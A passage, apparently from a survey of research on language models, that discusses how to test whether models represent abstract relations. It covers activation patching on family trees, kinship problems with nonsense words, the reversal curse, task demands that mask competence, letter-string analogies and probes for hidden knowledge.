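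Patching whole attention heads avoids part of this problem because it involves no trained map. The model computes each head's output, and researchers choose only which heads to patch. They can still pick heads that look important by chance, so they should choose the heads on one set of prompts and measure the effect of patching them on another.

In a convincing test for parthood, researchers would swap one relation for another and predict the new answer. A model should complete "A keyboard is a kind of" with something like "device". Researchers could replace its representation of the relation with the one from "A wheel is part of a" and see whether the answer changes to "computer". If it changed to "car" instead, the swap would have carried over the answer for wheels rather than the relation. Researchers would use one set of nouns to find where in the model to make the swap, then try it on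 new nouns and on multiple-choice versions of the question. They would also repeat the procedure on a model with random weights, where it should fail.

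## Does the relation carry over to new names, new wording and the reverse direction?

When a prompt states a relation, large models usually apply it correctly to names they have never seen, and can answer questions about it in either direction. They are less reliable when the prompt uses unfamiliar words for the relation. If a model learned the relation in training instead, it may recall a fact almost perfectly in one direction and not at all in the other.

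An abstract relational concept should not depend on which things are related or how someone words the case. Transfer is the most direct test of abstraction because it varies both. A model that has only memorised facts about wheels and cars cannot use them to answer a prompt about a blicket and a dax.

It matters whether the model gets the relation from the prompt or from training. If the prompt says "A blicket is part of a dax", the model only has to work out what follows. If the model read that sentence during training, it must first retrieve the fact from its weights, and it may fail to do so even if it understands what parts are. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, tested Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash both ways on the same facts about fictional celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, who directed *A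 Journey Through Time*. The sentences relevant to the test always put the name before the description. With all the sentences in the prompt, the model almost always picked the right name for a description. After fine-tuning on the same sentences, its accuracy was near zero.

### Moving Eve into another family

Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026), in *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, studied relations stated in the prompt. They tested 11 models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 families, with 0.6 to 70 billion weights, in 14 settings. The settings covered family trees, who is older or taller, which place is further north, whether one gene activates or represses another, and whether two variables are equal. A typical prompt reads "Alice has daughter Beth. Beth has daughter Carol." The model then has to say, without worked examples or fine-tuning, whether Carol's grandmother is Alice.

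In most settings, models with more than about ten billion weights reliably answered such questions, and they did as well when random three-letter strings replaced the names. They therefore did not need to know anything about the people, or even to recognise the names as names. But correct answers don't show how a model represents the family, so the researchers combined its internal states from two prompts:

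| Prompt | First sentence | Second sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Alice has daughter Beth | Beth has daughter Carol |
| Donor | Daisy has daughter Eve | Eve has daughter Fiona |

They saved the activation vectors for these sentences at every layer. In the control set, they replaced the vectors at the first "Beth" with those at the first "Eve" from the donor set. They then held the vectors for the two sentences fixed, with this replacement, and asked the model about Eve.

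The model might record a relation as a fact about one person, much as its vector for "France" contains facts about France. Eve's vectors would then carry something like "has mother Daisy" into the new family, and the model should answer that Eve's mother is Daisy. Alternatively, the model might represent the family's structure without names and attach each name to a place in it. Eve had the same place in her family as Beth had in hers, so Eve would take Beth's place and the model should answer that her mother is Alice.

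Gemma 3 27B, Qin and colleagues' main example, answered Alice and gave Daisy almost no more probability than before the swap. It also answered that Eve's daughter was Carol, and that Carol was still Alice's granddaughter. When asked who Alice's daughter was, it split the probability between Beth and Eve, which makes sense if both names now had the same place.

A record of word order cannot explain all of this, because after the swap it would read "Alice has daughter Eve. Beth has daughter Carol", which makes Alice the mother of Eve but gives Eve no daughter. The same objection applies if the model stores two separate mother–daughter pairs connected only by the repeated name "Beth". The researchers also exchanged the position information for Alice and Beth in two ways, and the answers hardly changed. The model seems to represent three places and two links, including the fact that the daughter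 in the first sentence is the mother in the second. Similar patterns appeared in every setting and in every model that could do the task.

### A name plus a role

The simplest way for a model to attach a name to a place would be to add two vectors:

vector at a name ≈ part for the name + part for the role

If this is right, the change from one role to another should be the same for everyone. In an invented example with two numbers per vector, the first number identifies the person, and the second is 1 for a grandmother and −1 for a granddaughter.

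| Person | As grandmother | As granddaughter |
|---|---|---|
| Daisy | (2, 1) | (2, −1) |
| Alice | (5, 1) | (5, −1) |
| Carol | (8, 1) | (8, −1) |

Subtracting Daisy's vector as a grandmother from her vector as a granddaughter gives (0, −2), because the part that identifies Daisy cancels out. Adding (0, −2) to Alice's vector as a grandmother, (5, 1), gives her vector as a granddaughter, (5, −1). Subtracting it from Carol's vector as a granddaughter, (8, −1), gives her vector as a grandmother, (8, 1). The four vectors for any two people in these two roles form a parallelogram, as the vectors for "king", "queen", "man" and "woman" were supposed to in the word-vector research of 2013.

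Qin and colleagues did this with real activation vectors. They obtained the difference from two prompts that put the same person first in one family and last in another, then applied it to a family with entirely different names. The models answered as if the first and last people in that family had switched roles. This is better evidence of abstraction than similar geometry alone, because a direction measured in one family changed the models' answers about another. The result held in most settings. The exceptions were all ordering relations, where they suspect that the vectors at later words also contained information about the roles, which the edit left unchanged.

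A model could work out that Carol is Alice's granddaughter while it reads, or only when a question requires it. To test this, the researchers used a donor prompt that differed from the original only in its first relation: "Alice has mother Beth. Beth has daughter Carol." Here Carol is Alice's sister. They moved the vectors for "has daughter Carol" from this prompt into the original. If the model had worked out Carol's relation to Alice while reading, its answers should then have fitted "sister", but they generally still fitted "granddaughter". The model therefore seems to store mainly pairwise links and combine them when asked.

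There were exceptions, mostly in family trees. When the researchers swapped the two prompts, so that the transplanted vectors came from the family in which Alice is a grandmother, Gemma 3 27B's answers matched the donor on some questions and the control on others. Its vectors apparently contained some conclusions already worked out, as well as links, and it is unclear what determines which of these the model uses.

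Another experiment changed a model's answer about a family relation in one direction but not in the other. Attention compares a query with a "key" at each earlier position and copies the "value" stored at the positions that match. Qin and colleagues found a small set of values that supply a name once the model has identified a role. When they replaced Alice's values with Daisy's, Gemma answered that Beth's mother was Daisy but that Alice's daughter was still Beth, and no family tree fits both answers. The model can answer yes-or-no questions by comparing roles, without retrieving a name, and editing keys changed those answers in both directions. So even when a model has one structure for a whole family, some of the steps that retrieve answers from it work in only one direction.

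These prompts were very short, with two sentences and three single-token names, and the Qwen models had their reasoning mode off. The method also needs a model that can do the task, since the model's own answers are used to work out what the altered states contain. Even fairly capable models, when told that Alice is taller than Beth and Beth is shorter than Carol, did not reliably answer that the order of Alice and Carol is unknown. Qin and colleagues replaced names such as "Alice" with random letters but kept relation words such as "daughter", so the experiments show that the structure is independent of names but do not show whether it is independent of the words for the relation.

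### When the relation words are new

Pashby (2026), in *The Concrete-Arbitrary Gap*, kept the names and changed the words for the relations. The test consisted of 500 kinship problems, each in a familiar version and in a version with nonsense words that the prompt defined. One pair went as follows, with everyone's sex given in both versions:

| | Familiar version | Nonsense version |
|---|---|---|
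| Definitions | None | nuk(x, y): x is a parent of y; wug(x, y): x and y are siblings |
| Facts | Ben is Eric's parent; Julia and Ben are siblings | nuk(Ben, Eric); wug(Julia, Ben) |
| Question | How is Julia related to Eric? | The same |
| Correct answer | Aunt | Aunt |

The nonsense version also defined a third word, "tor", for marriage, though this problem did not need it. The model only had to use the definitions, not guess what any word meant.

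The table gives the percentage of correct answers, first when the models had to answer directly and then when they had a reasoning budget of 512 tokens.

| Model | Familiar, direct | Nonsense, direct | Gap in points | Familiar, with reasoning | Nonsense, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.6 | 29.0 | 35.6 | 83.6 | 84.8 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 96.8 | 70.2 | 26.6 | 99.8 | 98.6 |
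| Gemma 4 31B | 98.2 | 86.2 | 12.0 | 99.6 | 99.8 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 98.4 | 93.0 | 5.4 | 96.8 | 95.4 |

Chance does not explain the gaps. Gemma 4 26B, for example, solved 135 problems only in the familiar version and 2 only in the nonsense version. But Qwen3.8-27B, which had the largest gap, often gave answers outside the permitted list, such as "sister" or "grandchild", and these all counted as wrong. Among its permitted answers, 82.0% were correct in the familiar version and 57.3% in the nonsense version. Qwen3.8-Max, which had the smallest gap, had trouble mainly with great-aunts and great-uncles. Without those problems, its gap was 1.4 points, which could be chance.

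Some of the errors were quite basic. In one problem, Adam and Kevin are married and Iris is Kevin's parent, so Adam is Iris's son-in-law. All four models got this right in familiar words. In the nonsense version, one answered "brother-in-law" and three answered "husband", which is Adam's relation to Kevin rather than to Iris.

Reasoning nearly closed the gap, mainly because the models did much better on the nonsense version. But with reasoning limited to 32 tokens, all four models did worse on that version than with reasoning switched off, perhaps because they had to stop before they had finished.

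### Reading the words and combining the facts

Pashby's result and the family-tree experiments seem to point in opposite directions, but both can be right if a model goes through two stages. It first interprets the words, which is fragile when they are unfamiliar, and then combines the relations by a procedure that works for any names and any wording. Errors in the first stage alone would produce a gap. Suppose a model combines facts correctly 98% of the time and always understands the familiar words, but understands each nonsense statement only 94% of the time. On a problem with two such statements, it would score 98% in the familiar version and

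0.98 × 0.94 × 0.94 ≈ 0.87

in the nonsense version. These invented rates come close to the real scores of Gemma 4 31B.

Some of Pashby's results fit this explanation. In three of the four models, the gap was largest for great-aunts and great-uncles, where the chain is longer and there are more nonsense statements to misread. In a follow-up with distracting extra facts, showing Gemma 4 31B a list of the 15 possible answers reduced its gap from 35.6 points to 4.0. The list contained no information about the family, so the model could evidently combine the relations in most of the problems it had failed. With the same list, Qwen3.8-27B went from scoring 11.6 points higher on familiar words to scoring 9.8 points higher on nonsense words.

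But the results would also fit a model that combines relations using associations among words like "parent", "sibling" and "aunt", and must first translate everything into those words. The nonsense prompts were also longer, used a notation resembling computer code, and sometimes gave the facts in a different order, and any of these differences could have contributed. Pashby accepts that the model may apply a general procedure after a fragile interpretation of the question, and concludes only that the whole system's competence depends on how the question is presented, because interpreting the question is part of solving it.

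The swap with Eve could help decide this. Researchers could describe Daisy's family in nonsense words and Alice's in familiar ones, then move Eve across as before. If Eve took Beth's place, the model would have given both families the same kind of structure despite the different vocabulary. This would do for relation words what the work on concept vectors did for question formats. Researchers should also ask the model separately what "wug(Julia, Ben)" means, and check whether the gap disappears on problems where it answers correctly. The dispute over letter-string analogies, covered in the next section, also concerns whether a failure caused by unfamiliar notation counts against a competence.

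### Facts that work in only one direction

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found in *The Reversal Curse* that GPT-3 could almost never reverse facts it had learned in training. They fine-tuned it on invented statements such as "The composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne". Given the description, the model produced the name 96.7% of the time, but given the name, it produced the description only 0.1% of the time. In a second set of statements, the name came first. The model was then right 50.0% of the time in the trained order and never in reverse, where the correct name was no more probable than a random one.

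GPT-4 showed a similar gap with real people. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. This comparison is less clear-cut because Berglund and colleagues did not know exactly what GPT-4 was trained on. GPT-4 could easily reverse a fact stated in the prompt. Given "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer", it could infer that Pfeiffer's son is Tom Cruise, but it could not name him when given only her name.

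One explanation is that in next-word training, a model only learns to predict the later part of a sentence from the earlier part. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, training on facts in one direction leaves the weights needed to answer the reverse question at zero.

The failure could also mean that the model doesn't know how "father" and "son" are connected. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, separated these possibilities by training small models from scratch, which let them control everything the models read. The training text described groups of invented people, with pairs of statements such as "A is the father of B" and "B is the son of A". For some test groups, it contained only the first statement of each pair. The models then faced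 two kinds of question:

| Question, after training on "A is the father of B" | Answer | Order of the people | Relation word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is the son of A? | B | As in training | New for this pair |
| Who is the father of B? | A | Reversed | As in training |

Accuracy on the first kind of question rose above 95% under good conditions, while accuracy on the second kind peaked at about 50%. If the models lacked the connection between "father" and "son", the first kind should have been harder. Reversal lowered accuracy similarly for symmetric relations like "friend", where there is no second word to learn. When the training text gave people's jobs in both orders, the difference between the directions almost vanished. So the reversal curse seems to be mainly a problem of order, not of missing relational meaning. But a model could also answer "Who is the son of A?" from a bare association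 from A to B, so this kind of test is most convincing when A has several relatives to choose from.

Zhu and colleagues also gave the models prompts about people who were not in the training text, such as "A is the father of B. B is the son of". After training on 2,000 groups, a 12-layer model almost never completed these correctly. After 10,000 groups, it was right 95% of the time when the text described each group in ten different ways, but only 13.5% of the time with one description per group. Varied wording evidently helped the model learn something that carries over to new names.

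Recall of stored facts, however, got worse with more training groups. At 200,000 groups, accuracy on questions like "Who is the son of A?" fell below 5%, apparently because a model of fixed size could not memorise so many names. A model can therefore fail a test on stored relations because it has not memorised the names, while still handling the relation correctly in a prompt. But a model could also pass the prompts while ignoring both relation words, because after "A is the father of B. B is the son of", A is the only other name available. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that such shallow matching may explain part of the success.

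Success on a reversal test can also mislead because training may have given the model practice at the reverse question. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) examined training methods that hide part of a sentence and make the model fill it in. These methods raised accuracy on reversed facts about fictional celebrities from near zero to 86.4% in a BERT model and 45.0% in Gemma 3 4B. If the first item in a fact was never hidden, accuracy fell back to zero. The models succeeded only when training had made them predict the first item from the second.

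The vectors for a fact and its reverse also remained far apart, and a linear probe did not reveal a consistent step from one to the other. Coda-Forno and colleagues suggest that the models stored two separate entries instead of one fact that can be used in both directions. As with clustering, distance is weak evidence that the two vectors share nothing, and they acknowledge that a nonlinear connection is possible.

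### Which way round is the relation?

Cao, Nohejl and Yanaka (2026), in *Evaluating Semantic Relation Knowledge through Bidirectional Relation Prediction from Gloss Pairs*, tested models' existing knowledge of opposites, categories and parts. They used dictionary definitions instead of words because words can be ambiguous. For example, "night" is the opposite of "day" in one sense and part of a day in another. Words that often appear together can also give away the answer. A model might be given the definitions "a circular frame that turns on an axle" and "a motor vehicle for a few passengers", and have to choose the relation between them from five labels. It was then given the same definitions in the opposite order, and its answer counted only if both choices were correct.

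The 3,069 pairs of meanings had definitions in English, Greek, Romanian, Turkish and Japanese. None of the 17 models, which included GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra, had an average F1 score above 0.5. The table shows the average across models when the prompt contained no examples.

| Relation | Right in both orders | Right in one order | Wrong in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposites | 50% | 21% | 29% |
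| Category membership | 22% | 39% | 40% |
| Part and whole | 3% | 18% | 79% |

When a model was right about category membership in only one order, it had given the same label in both orders 68% of the time, or 74% with five examples in the prompt. This is like saying both that a dog is a kind of animal and that an animal is a kind of dog. Cao and colleagues see this as a sign that the models know little about the direction of the relation. A simpler possibility is that a model favours one label, since always choosing "more general term" would also give one right answer per pair.

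A small classifier trained on vectors of the definitions scored 0.31 for parts and wholes, while the best of the 17 models scored 0.20. The definitions therefore contain usable information about the relation. But the classifier had labelled examples to learn from, and may have relied on what definitions of parts or wholes typically look like. Cao and colleagues also switched reasoning off and did not test people, so it is hard to know how much of the difficulty comes from the task. However, among the models that beat a random baseline both with and without examples, scores varied little between language pairs, so whatever they knew about the relations carried over to new wording.

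### Designing a transfer test

A good transfer test changes one thing at a time, so that a failure has few possible causes.

| What to vary | What to hold fixed | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Names | Relation words and sentence structure | Memorised facts |
| Relation words | Facts, names, question and prompt length | Dependence on familiar vocabulary |
| Direction of the question | The fact itself | Storage in one direction, or neglect of order |
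| Relation | Names and their positions | Choosing a name by association |
| Source of the fact (prompt or training) | Facts and questions | Failure to retrieve |

Testing the reverse direction requires care because swapping the two items does not always give a valid inverse, as *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out. For example, "A dog is an animal" implies that animals include dogs, but not that an animal is a dog.

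Testing the reverse direction requires more than symmetric relations, because a model that ignores order will pass on those. Shaki, La Malfa and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Logical Capabilities of Large Language Models via Out-of-Context Representation Learning*, added new tokens to Llama 3 8B and trained only their vectors. After learning which tokens were equal, the model judged 75% of reversed statements correctly. But after learning only that some tokens were smaller than others, it judged only 1% of reversed statements correctly, because it accepted nearly all of them. It may have learned to answer yes, since its training on that relation contained only true statements. Shaki and colleagues attribute the reversal curse to the ambiguity of "is". However, their model only had to judge statements that contained both items, which is easier than producing a missing name.

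The wrong answers in a test should be as plausible as the right one. For one test, Lampinen and colleagues built a hierarchy of 110 categories out of nonsense words. If "gruds are rony" was true, a wrong option might be "gruds are zept", where "zept" was true of some other category, so a model could not find the answer just by recognising a word that fits the sentence. Fine-tuned models did better than chance on reversals in this test, but perhaps only because related facts helped. For instance, knowing that eagles have wings makes it easier to guess that they are birds.

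For parthood, a prompt might be "A blicket is part of a dax. The dax is next to a mip." The model should answer that the dax has a blicket as a part, that the dax is not part of the blicket, and that the mip is next to the dax. If it names the mip as a part, it is probably choosing by association. If it accepts that the dax is part of the blicket, it is ignoring order. Other versions would use new names, swap the two relations, or replace "is part of" with a defined nonsense word. To test a model that has been trained on the same facts, researchers would first ask about each fact in the trained order, then ask the reverse question only about the facts it can recall.

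## Can a model have the competence and still fail the test?

A model can contain a general method for a task and still give wrong answers because something outside that method interferes. Millière and Rathkopf use the term "auxiliary oversight" for the assumption that a model that fails a test always lacks the competence.

### What can hide a competence

Millière and Rathkopf describe three kinds of auxiliary factor. One is task demands, which are whatever a test requires besides the competence under test. To test whether a model handles subject-verb agreement, for example, a researcher could show it "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied", ask which is better English, and tell it to reply with 1 or 2. The model then has to interpret the question, compare the two sentences and match its verdict to a number, none of which it needs to do to write "has" after "every child".

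A model may also fail because it does too little computation before it answers. Geiping and colleagues built an experimental model in 2025 that can refine its internal state for a variable number of rounds before it produces a word. It had to fill the gap in a sentence about someone who puts glow sticks in jars and needs larger jars because "the ___ were too big". After a few rounds it favoured "jars", and after more rounds it favoured "glow sticks", the correct answer. Writing out their reasoning helps ordinary models in a similar way, as it did on the kinship problems with nonsense words.

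Finally, one mechanism can interfere with another. Nanda and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on addition that wraps around, like adding hours on a clock. Partway through training, the network had a general method for such sums but still stored memorised answers to its training examples. The memorised answers caused errors on new sums until further training removed them.

The clock arithmetic is the most convincing case, because researchers found the general method inside the network. In the other two, we infer the competence from success under different conditions, and those conditions may have supplied it. The inference is fairly safe for extra rounds of processing, which add no information about jars, but it needs more scrutiny when the question changes.

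### Judgements and probabilities

Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared two ways of testing what a model has learned about language. The first is to give the model "The keys to the cabinet" and check whether "are" is more probable than "is" as the next word. The second is to quote the same words in a question, ask which word is most likely to come next, and compare the probabilities of the two answers. Hu and Levy tried three styles of question on three models from Google's Flan-T5 family and three versions of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

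| Task | Material | Direct measurement | What the question asks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the last word | 384 simple sentences and 222 news items | Probability of the actual word | The next word |
| Choose the plausible word | 395 pairs, such as "The archer released the arrow/interview" | Which word is more probable | One of the two words |
| Judge a single sentence | 735 pairs, one grammatical and one not | Which sentence is more probable | "Yes" or "No" for each |
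| Compare two sentences | The same 735 pairs | Which sentence is more probable | "1" or "2" |

Direct measurement gave the best result in nearly every comparison. The two methods also agreed less on individual items as the question moved further from simply predicting a word. But direct measurement is not always the fairer test. In a small follow-up in Chinese, a GPT-3.5 model chose the right sentence 60% of the time by direct measurement and 80% of the time when asked. Hu and Levy suggest that a model optimised for English may have needed the extra Chinese text in the question.

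One proposal is that a model's competence lies in the probabilities it assigns to sentences, and its performance in its replies to prompts. The linguist Roni Katzir had argued that the distinction does not apply to language models. He reasoned that people can correct a slip if they have more time, but a model computes the same probabilities however long it has, so any failure is a failure of competence. This argument was reasonable for models that had to answer at once, but it is much weaker for models that reason before answering and get more right when they reason for longer.

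In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) asked whether demanding tests hurt the performance of weaker models most, as they do with younger children. They tested 13 models with 1 to 70 billion weights. For grammar and word prediction, they compared measuring the model directly with asking it a question. For number puzzles and trick problems, they compared having the model choose an answer with having it write one. In one trick problem, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The coat costs $1.50, but $3 comes to mind first.

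The gap between the easier and the harder format generally shrank as models grew. The trend was statistically significant for number puzzles (p = 0.009), word prediction (p = 0.005) and, only just, grammar (p = 0.046), but not for the trick problems. In the Pythia family, the gap hardly changed with size on several tasks. The researchers also tracked one model with seven billion weights through its training, and it showed ability at number puzzles and word prediction earlier in the easier format than in the harder one.

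Guessing could explain part of the gap between formats on number puzzles, because a model that knows nothing will sometimes choose the right answer from a list but will almost never write it unaided. The results for grammar and word prediction are more reliable, because guessing gives 50% in both grammar formats, and both word prediction formats measure the probability of the same word.

An easier format can also let a model succeed without competence. Association between "wheel" and "car" can be enough to make "car" probable after "A wheel is part of a", but it is less help when a question asks which thing is part of the other. A model that does better on the sentence than on the question may therefore have the competence and fail to show it on the question, or it may have completed the sentence by association alone.

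*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar problem with false-belief tests, which ask what someone with a mistaken belief will think or do. A model without instruction training may be unable to answer in the required format but still assign a higher probability to the right continuation.

### Practice for people, none for models

Tests that compare models with people can also place different demands on each. Yair Lakretz and colleagues (2022) found that people did better than language models at subject–verb agreement across nested clauses. In Chomsky's sentence about the man, the boy and the students, for example, "is" has to agree with "man" despite the words between them. Andrew Lampinen (2023) noticed that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received no introduction to the task. When he put a few examples in the prompt, models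 did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced.

A handful of example sentences could hardly have taught the models English agreement from scratch, and the human participants had practised too. The original comparison was therefore weak evidence that models lack the competence.

### A new alphabet

The dispute over letter-string analogies is harder to settle. A simple problem of this kind is

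a b c d → a b c e
i j k l → ?

Most people answer "i j k m", because the last letter moves one place forward in the alphabet. In 2023 Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu gave GPT-3 and 57 students many such problems, including harder ones with longer strings or with numbers in place of letters. GPT-3 scored above the students' average on most types of problem, and they concluded that an ability to reason by analogy had emerged in the model.

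GPT-3's training data contained the ordinary alphabet many times, so critics tested it with altered ones. Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, shuffled the letters, stated the new order in the prompt, and also tried larger steps between letters. Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used 28 alphabets with 2 to 20 letters out of place, and others made of symbols. On the simplest problems, people averaged 75% across all the alphabets, GPT-3 49%, GPT-4 45% and GPT-3.5 35%. People's accuracy stayed roughly level as the alphabets became less familiar, while the models' accuracy fell sharply. The human advantage was larger on these problems than on those with one added complication, where people averaged 36% and GPT-4 27%.

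Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, blamed counting. Here is one of their problems:

In one letter-string problem, the alphabet includes the sequences "… k w b f z t …" and "… q a h v g m …". If "q a h v" changes to "q a h m", what does "k w b f" change to?

In this alphabet, v is the 16th letter and m is the 18th, so the last letter moves forward two places. The 7th letter is f and the 9th is t, so the answer is "k w b t".

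| Answer | What would produce it |
|---|---|
| k w b t | Moving two places along the new alphabet |
| k w b z | Moving one place along the new alphabet |
| k w b h | Moving two places along the ordinary alphabet |
| k w b m | Copying the new letter from the example |

Only "k w b z" looks like a counting error. Webb and colleagues argued that solving these problems requires converting letters into positions, which language models do badly. So they tested a version of GPT-4 that could write and run short programs, which it usually used to look up positions. Without programs, GPT-4 did much worse than people, but with them it did about as well. The researchers' error counts imply that it solved 40 of 60 problems with a step of one and 30 of 60 with a step of two. It did almost as well with a second, newly invented alphabet, so it had not simply memorised published problems.

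Results on ten problems support the counting explanation. In these, GPT-4 had to extend a sequence by a letter two places on. It used a program to measure the step on the one problem it got right, but not on the nine it got wrong. In the main comparison, however, GPT-4 with programs could also write out its reasoning, while GPT-4 without programs had to give only its answer. The improvement may have come from counting, from writing out the reasoning, or from both.

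Lewis and Mitchell reply that solving the problems does not require knowing the letters' positions. One can step from v to g to m, and then from f to z to t, without knowing that f is the seventh letter. They had also checked that the models could do this. GPT-4 always named the next letter correctly, and it named the previous one 97% of the time even when letters had moved. Millière and Rathkopf answer that even someone who steps along the alphabet has to keep track of how many steps to take, and that people can look back at the alphabet as they go.

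Counting seems a poor explanation for failures on problems with a step of one, where there is almost nothing to count. Too little computation is a better candidate, because a model that can find the next letter when asked may be unable to do so as part of a longer problem that it must answer immediately. Lewis and Mitchell wanted to know whether a model understands "next" in an unfamiliar order, but the program removes that order by turning the example into 13 14 15 16 → 13 14 15 18, a familiar kind of number sequence.

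In *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, Long, Xu and Parhi (2026) gave five recent models Webb and colleagues' problems, 600 for each step size.

| Model | Step of one | Step of two |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 99.2% | 97.3% |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.5% | 85.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3% | 62.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.7% | 29.5% |

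People had averaged 51.5% with a step of two. Failure on a shuffled alphabet is not a limit on language models in general. With low reasoning effort, GPT-5.4 solved 89.3% of the problems with a step of one, about ten percentage points less than with high effort, which fits the idea that the amount of computation matters. The newer models may have trained on these problems, which Webb and colleagues had put online, and Long and colleagues used only one alphabet. But exposure alone evidently doesn't guarantee success, because the models differ widely.

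Some low scores may reflect a different reading of the problem. In one type of problem, the solver has to replace a letter that is out of order. With a step of two, Qwen3.8-27B solved 3% of these problems and GLM-5.3 solved 7%. GPT-4 with programs had solved none of 20, but 16 of its answers followed another rule that also fitted the example. GPT-5.4 solved at least 93%, so a model can work out the intended rule.

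This evidence doesn't settle whether the GPT-4 of 2024 could reason by analogy in a new alphabet. It often solved the problems when it used a program but failed when it had to answer at once, also often. Whether its success with a program shows that GPT-4 had the competence depends on how much of the analogy the program solved.

### More inside than the answers show

Researchers can also look for the missing competence in a model's activation vectors. In *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects*, He, Nie and colleagues (2025) tested Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen models in three ways. They trained a probe on the models' activations, measured the probabilities the models gave to sentences, and asked the models questions. Some sentence pairs tested form ("Mice are/was hurting a waiter") and others tested meaning ("Helmet/Cap can absorb shocks"). On syntax, a probe of the last layer scored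 97% and questions scored 56.1%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, with direct probabilities in between. All three methods gave better results for form than for meaning.

He and colleagues treat the probe's score as the best measure of competence. But the probe had learned from labelled examples, while the models had to answer the questions with none. This is the same kind of mismatch that Lampinen found between people and models. To correct for what the probe might learn by itself, He and colleagues also trained it on random vectors, one for each sentence, and calculated

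corrected score = probe's score × 2 × (1 − r)

where r is the score on random vectors. If r is 0.5, the score stays the same, and if r is 0.6, it falls by a fifth. However, random vectors contain no information about words. A probe that relies on one telltale word would score about 0.5 on them and lose nothing, so this correction is a weaker safeguard than a control task that keeps the words and changes the labels.

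One of their own results shows the problem. For sentences that leave out a repeated word, a probe that read only the last token's vector already did well at the embedding layer, where that vector contains nothing about the rest of the sentence, so the last token alone was enough. In the pair about mice, by contrast, both sentences end in "waiter", so a successful probe must use something the model has computed from earlier words.

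The comparison of base models with chat models gives better evidence of an auxiliary factor. Chat models, which have extra training in following instructions, answered questions about form considerably better than base models, though the probe's scores were almost the same for both. The training seems to have improved the models' answers without much changing the information about grammar inside them.

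Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, looked for facts that a model has stored but does not express. They asked three models about 1,700 questions on four relations: who someone's spouse is, who made a product, which label released a record and who wrote a book. For each question they sampled 1,000 answers from the model, and added the correct one if it was missing. Their measure of knowledge is

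K = correct–incorrect pairs ranked the right way round / all such pairs

The researchers calculated K, which measures how well correct answers are ranked above wrong ones, separately for three measures: the probability that the model would write the answer, the probability that it would call the answer true, and the score from a linear probe trained to recognise correct answers. The model has *hidden knowledge* if the probe ranks answers better than every measure based on output probabilities. One question was who produces the Volvo B58, a bus that shares the name B58 with a BMW engine.

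| Answer | Correct? | Probability of writing it | Probability of "True" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |

Pairing each of two correct answers with each of four incorrect ones gives eight pairs. Ranking answers by the probability of writing them gets three pairs right, ranking them by the probability of "True" gets five right, and ranking them with the probe gets all eight right. Averaged over the three models, K was 40% higher for the probe than for the best output-based measure. The gap was 57% for Gemma 2 9B but only 14% for Llama 3 8B.

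In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. This is less surprising when there are few wrong answers, since with only four, a random ranking would put the correct one first a fifth of the time. The average gap in K is better evidence because it does not depend on getting a whole ranking right.

Gekhman and colleagues have a stronger answer than He and colleagues to the objection that the probe did the learning. They kept the facts in the test questions out of the probe's training data, and a probe cannot learn who wrote one book from examples about others. Its training examples of correct answers also came from the model's own output, so they gave it no basis for favoring the answers added by hand. But the probe could have learned general signs of a good answer, such as a company name that repeats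 a word from the question. In the example, that sign alone would put both Volvo answers first. Researchers could check for this with the mismatched-pair test that exposed the word-pair classifiers, by attaching each correct answer to a different question about the same relation and seeing whether its score falls.

Even without such a shortcut, the result shows that the model stores the information, not that it can answer the question. Using the probe to choose among the sampled answers raised average accuracy only from 21.2% to 23.7%. Adding the correct answer to the candidates raised it to 32.0%. If a model recognises an answer but almost never produces it, its competence depends on whether the task is to recognise answers or to produce them.

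### Making an excuse testable

Wording, format, length and the way a model splits words into tokens can all affect a score, so researchers can blame any failure on one of these factors rather than a lack of competence. Linguists faced the same problem when they blamed memory for sentences that speakers could not follow. Researchers can test such an explanation by naming the factor in advance, varying it while holding everything else fixed, and checking whether removing it restores performance on cases not used in training.

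The counting explanation meets these conditions only in part. Webb and colleagues proposed it after the failures, and their test gave the model both programs and room to reason. The best support for the explanation is the success with a second alphabet. A cleaner experiment would print each letter's position beside it and test the model with and without written reasoning. If counting is the obstacle, printed positions should help even when the model must answer at once. They should help more with a step of two than with a step of one, and not at all when the task is only to remove a repeated letter. Lewis and Mitchell could object that numbers make the alphabet familiar again, so another version should list which letter follows which.

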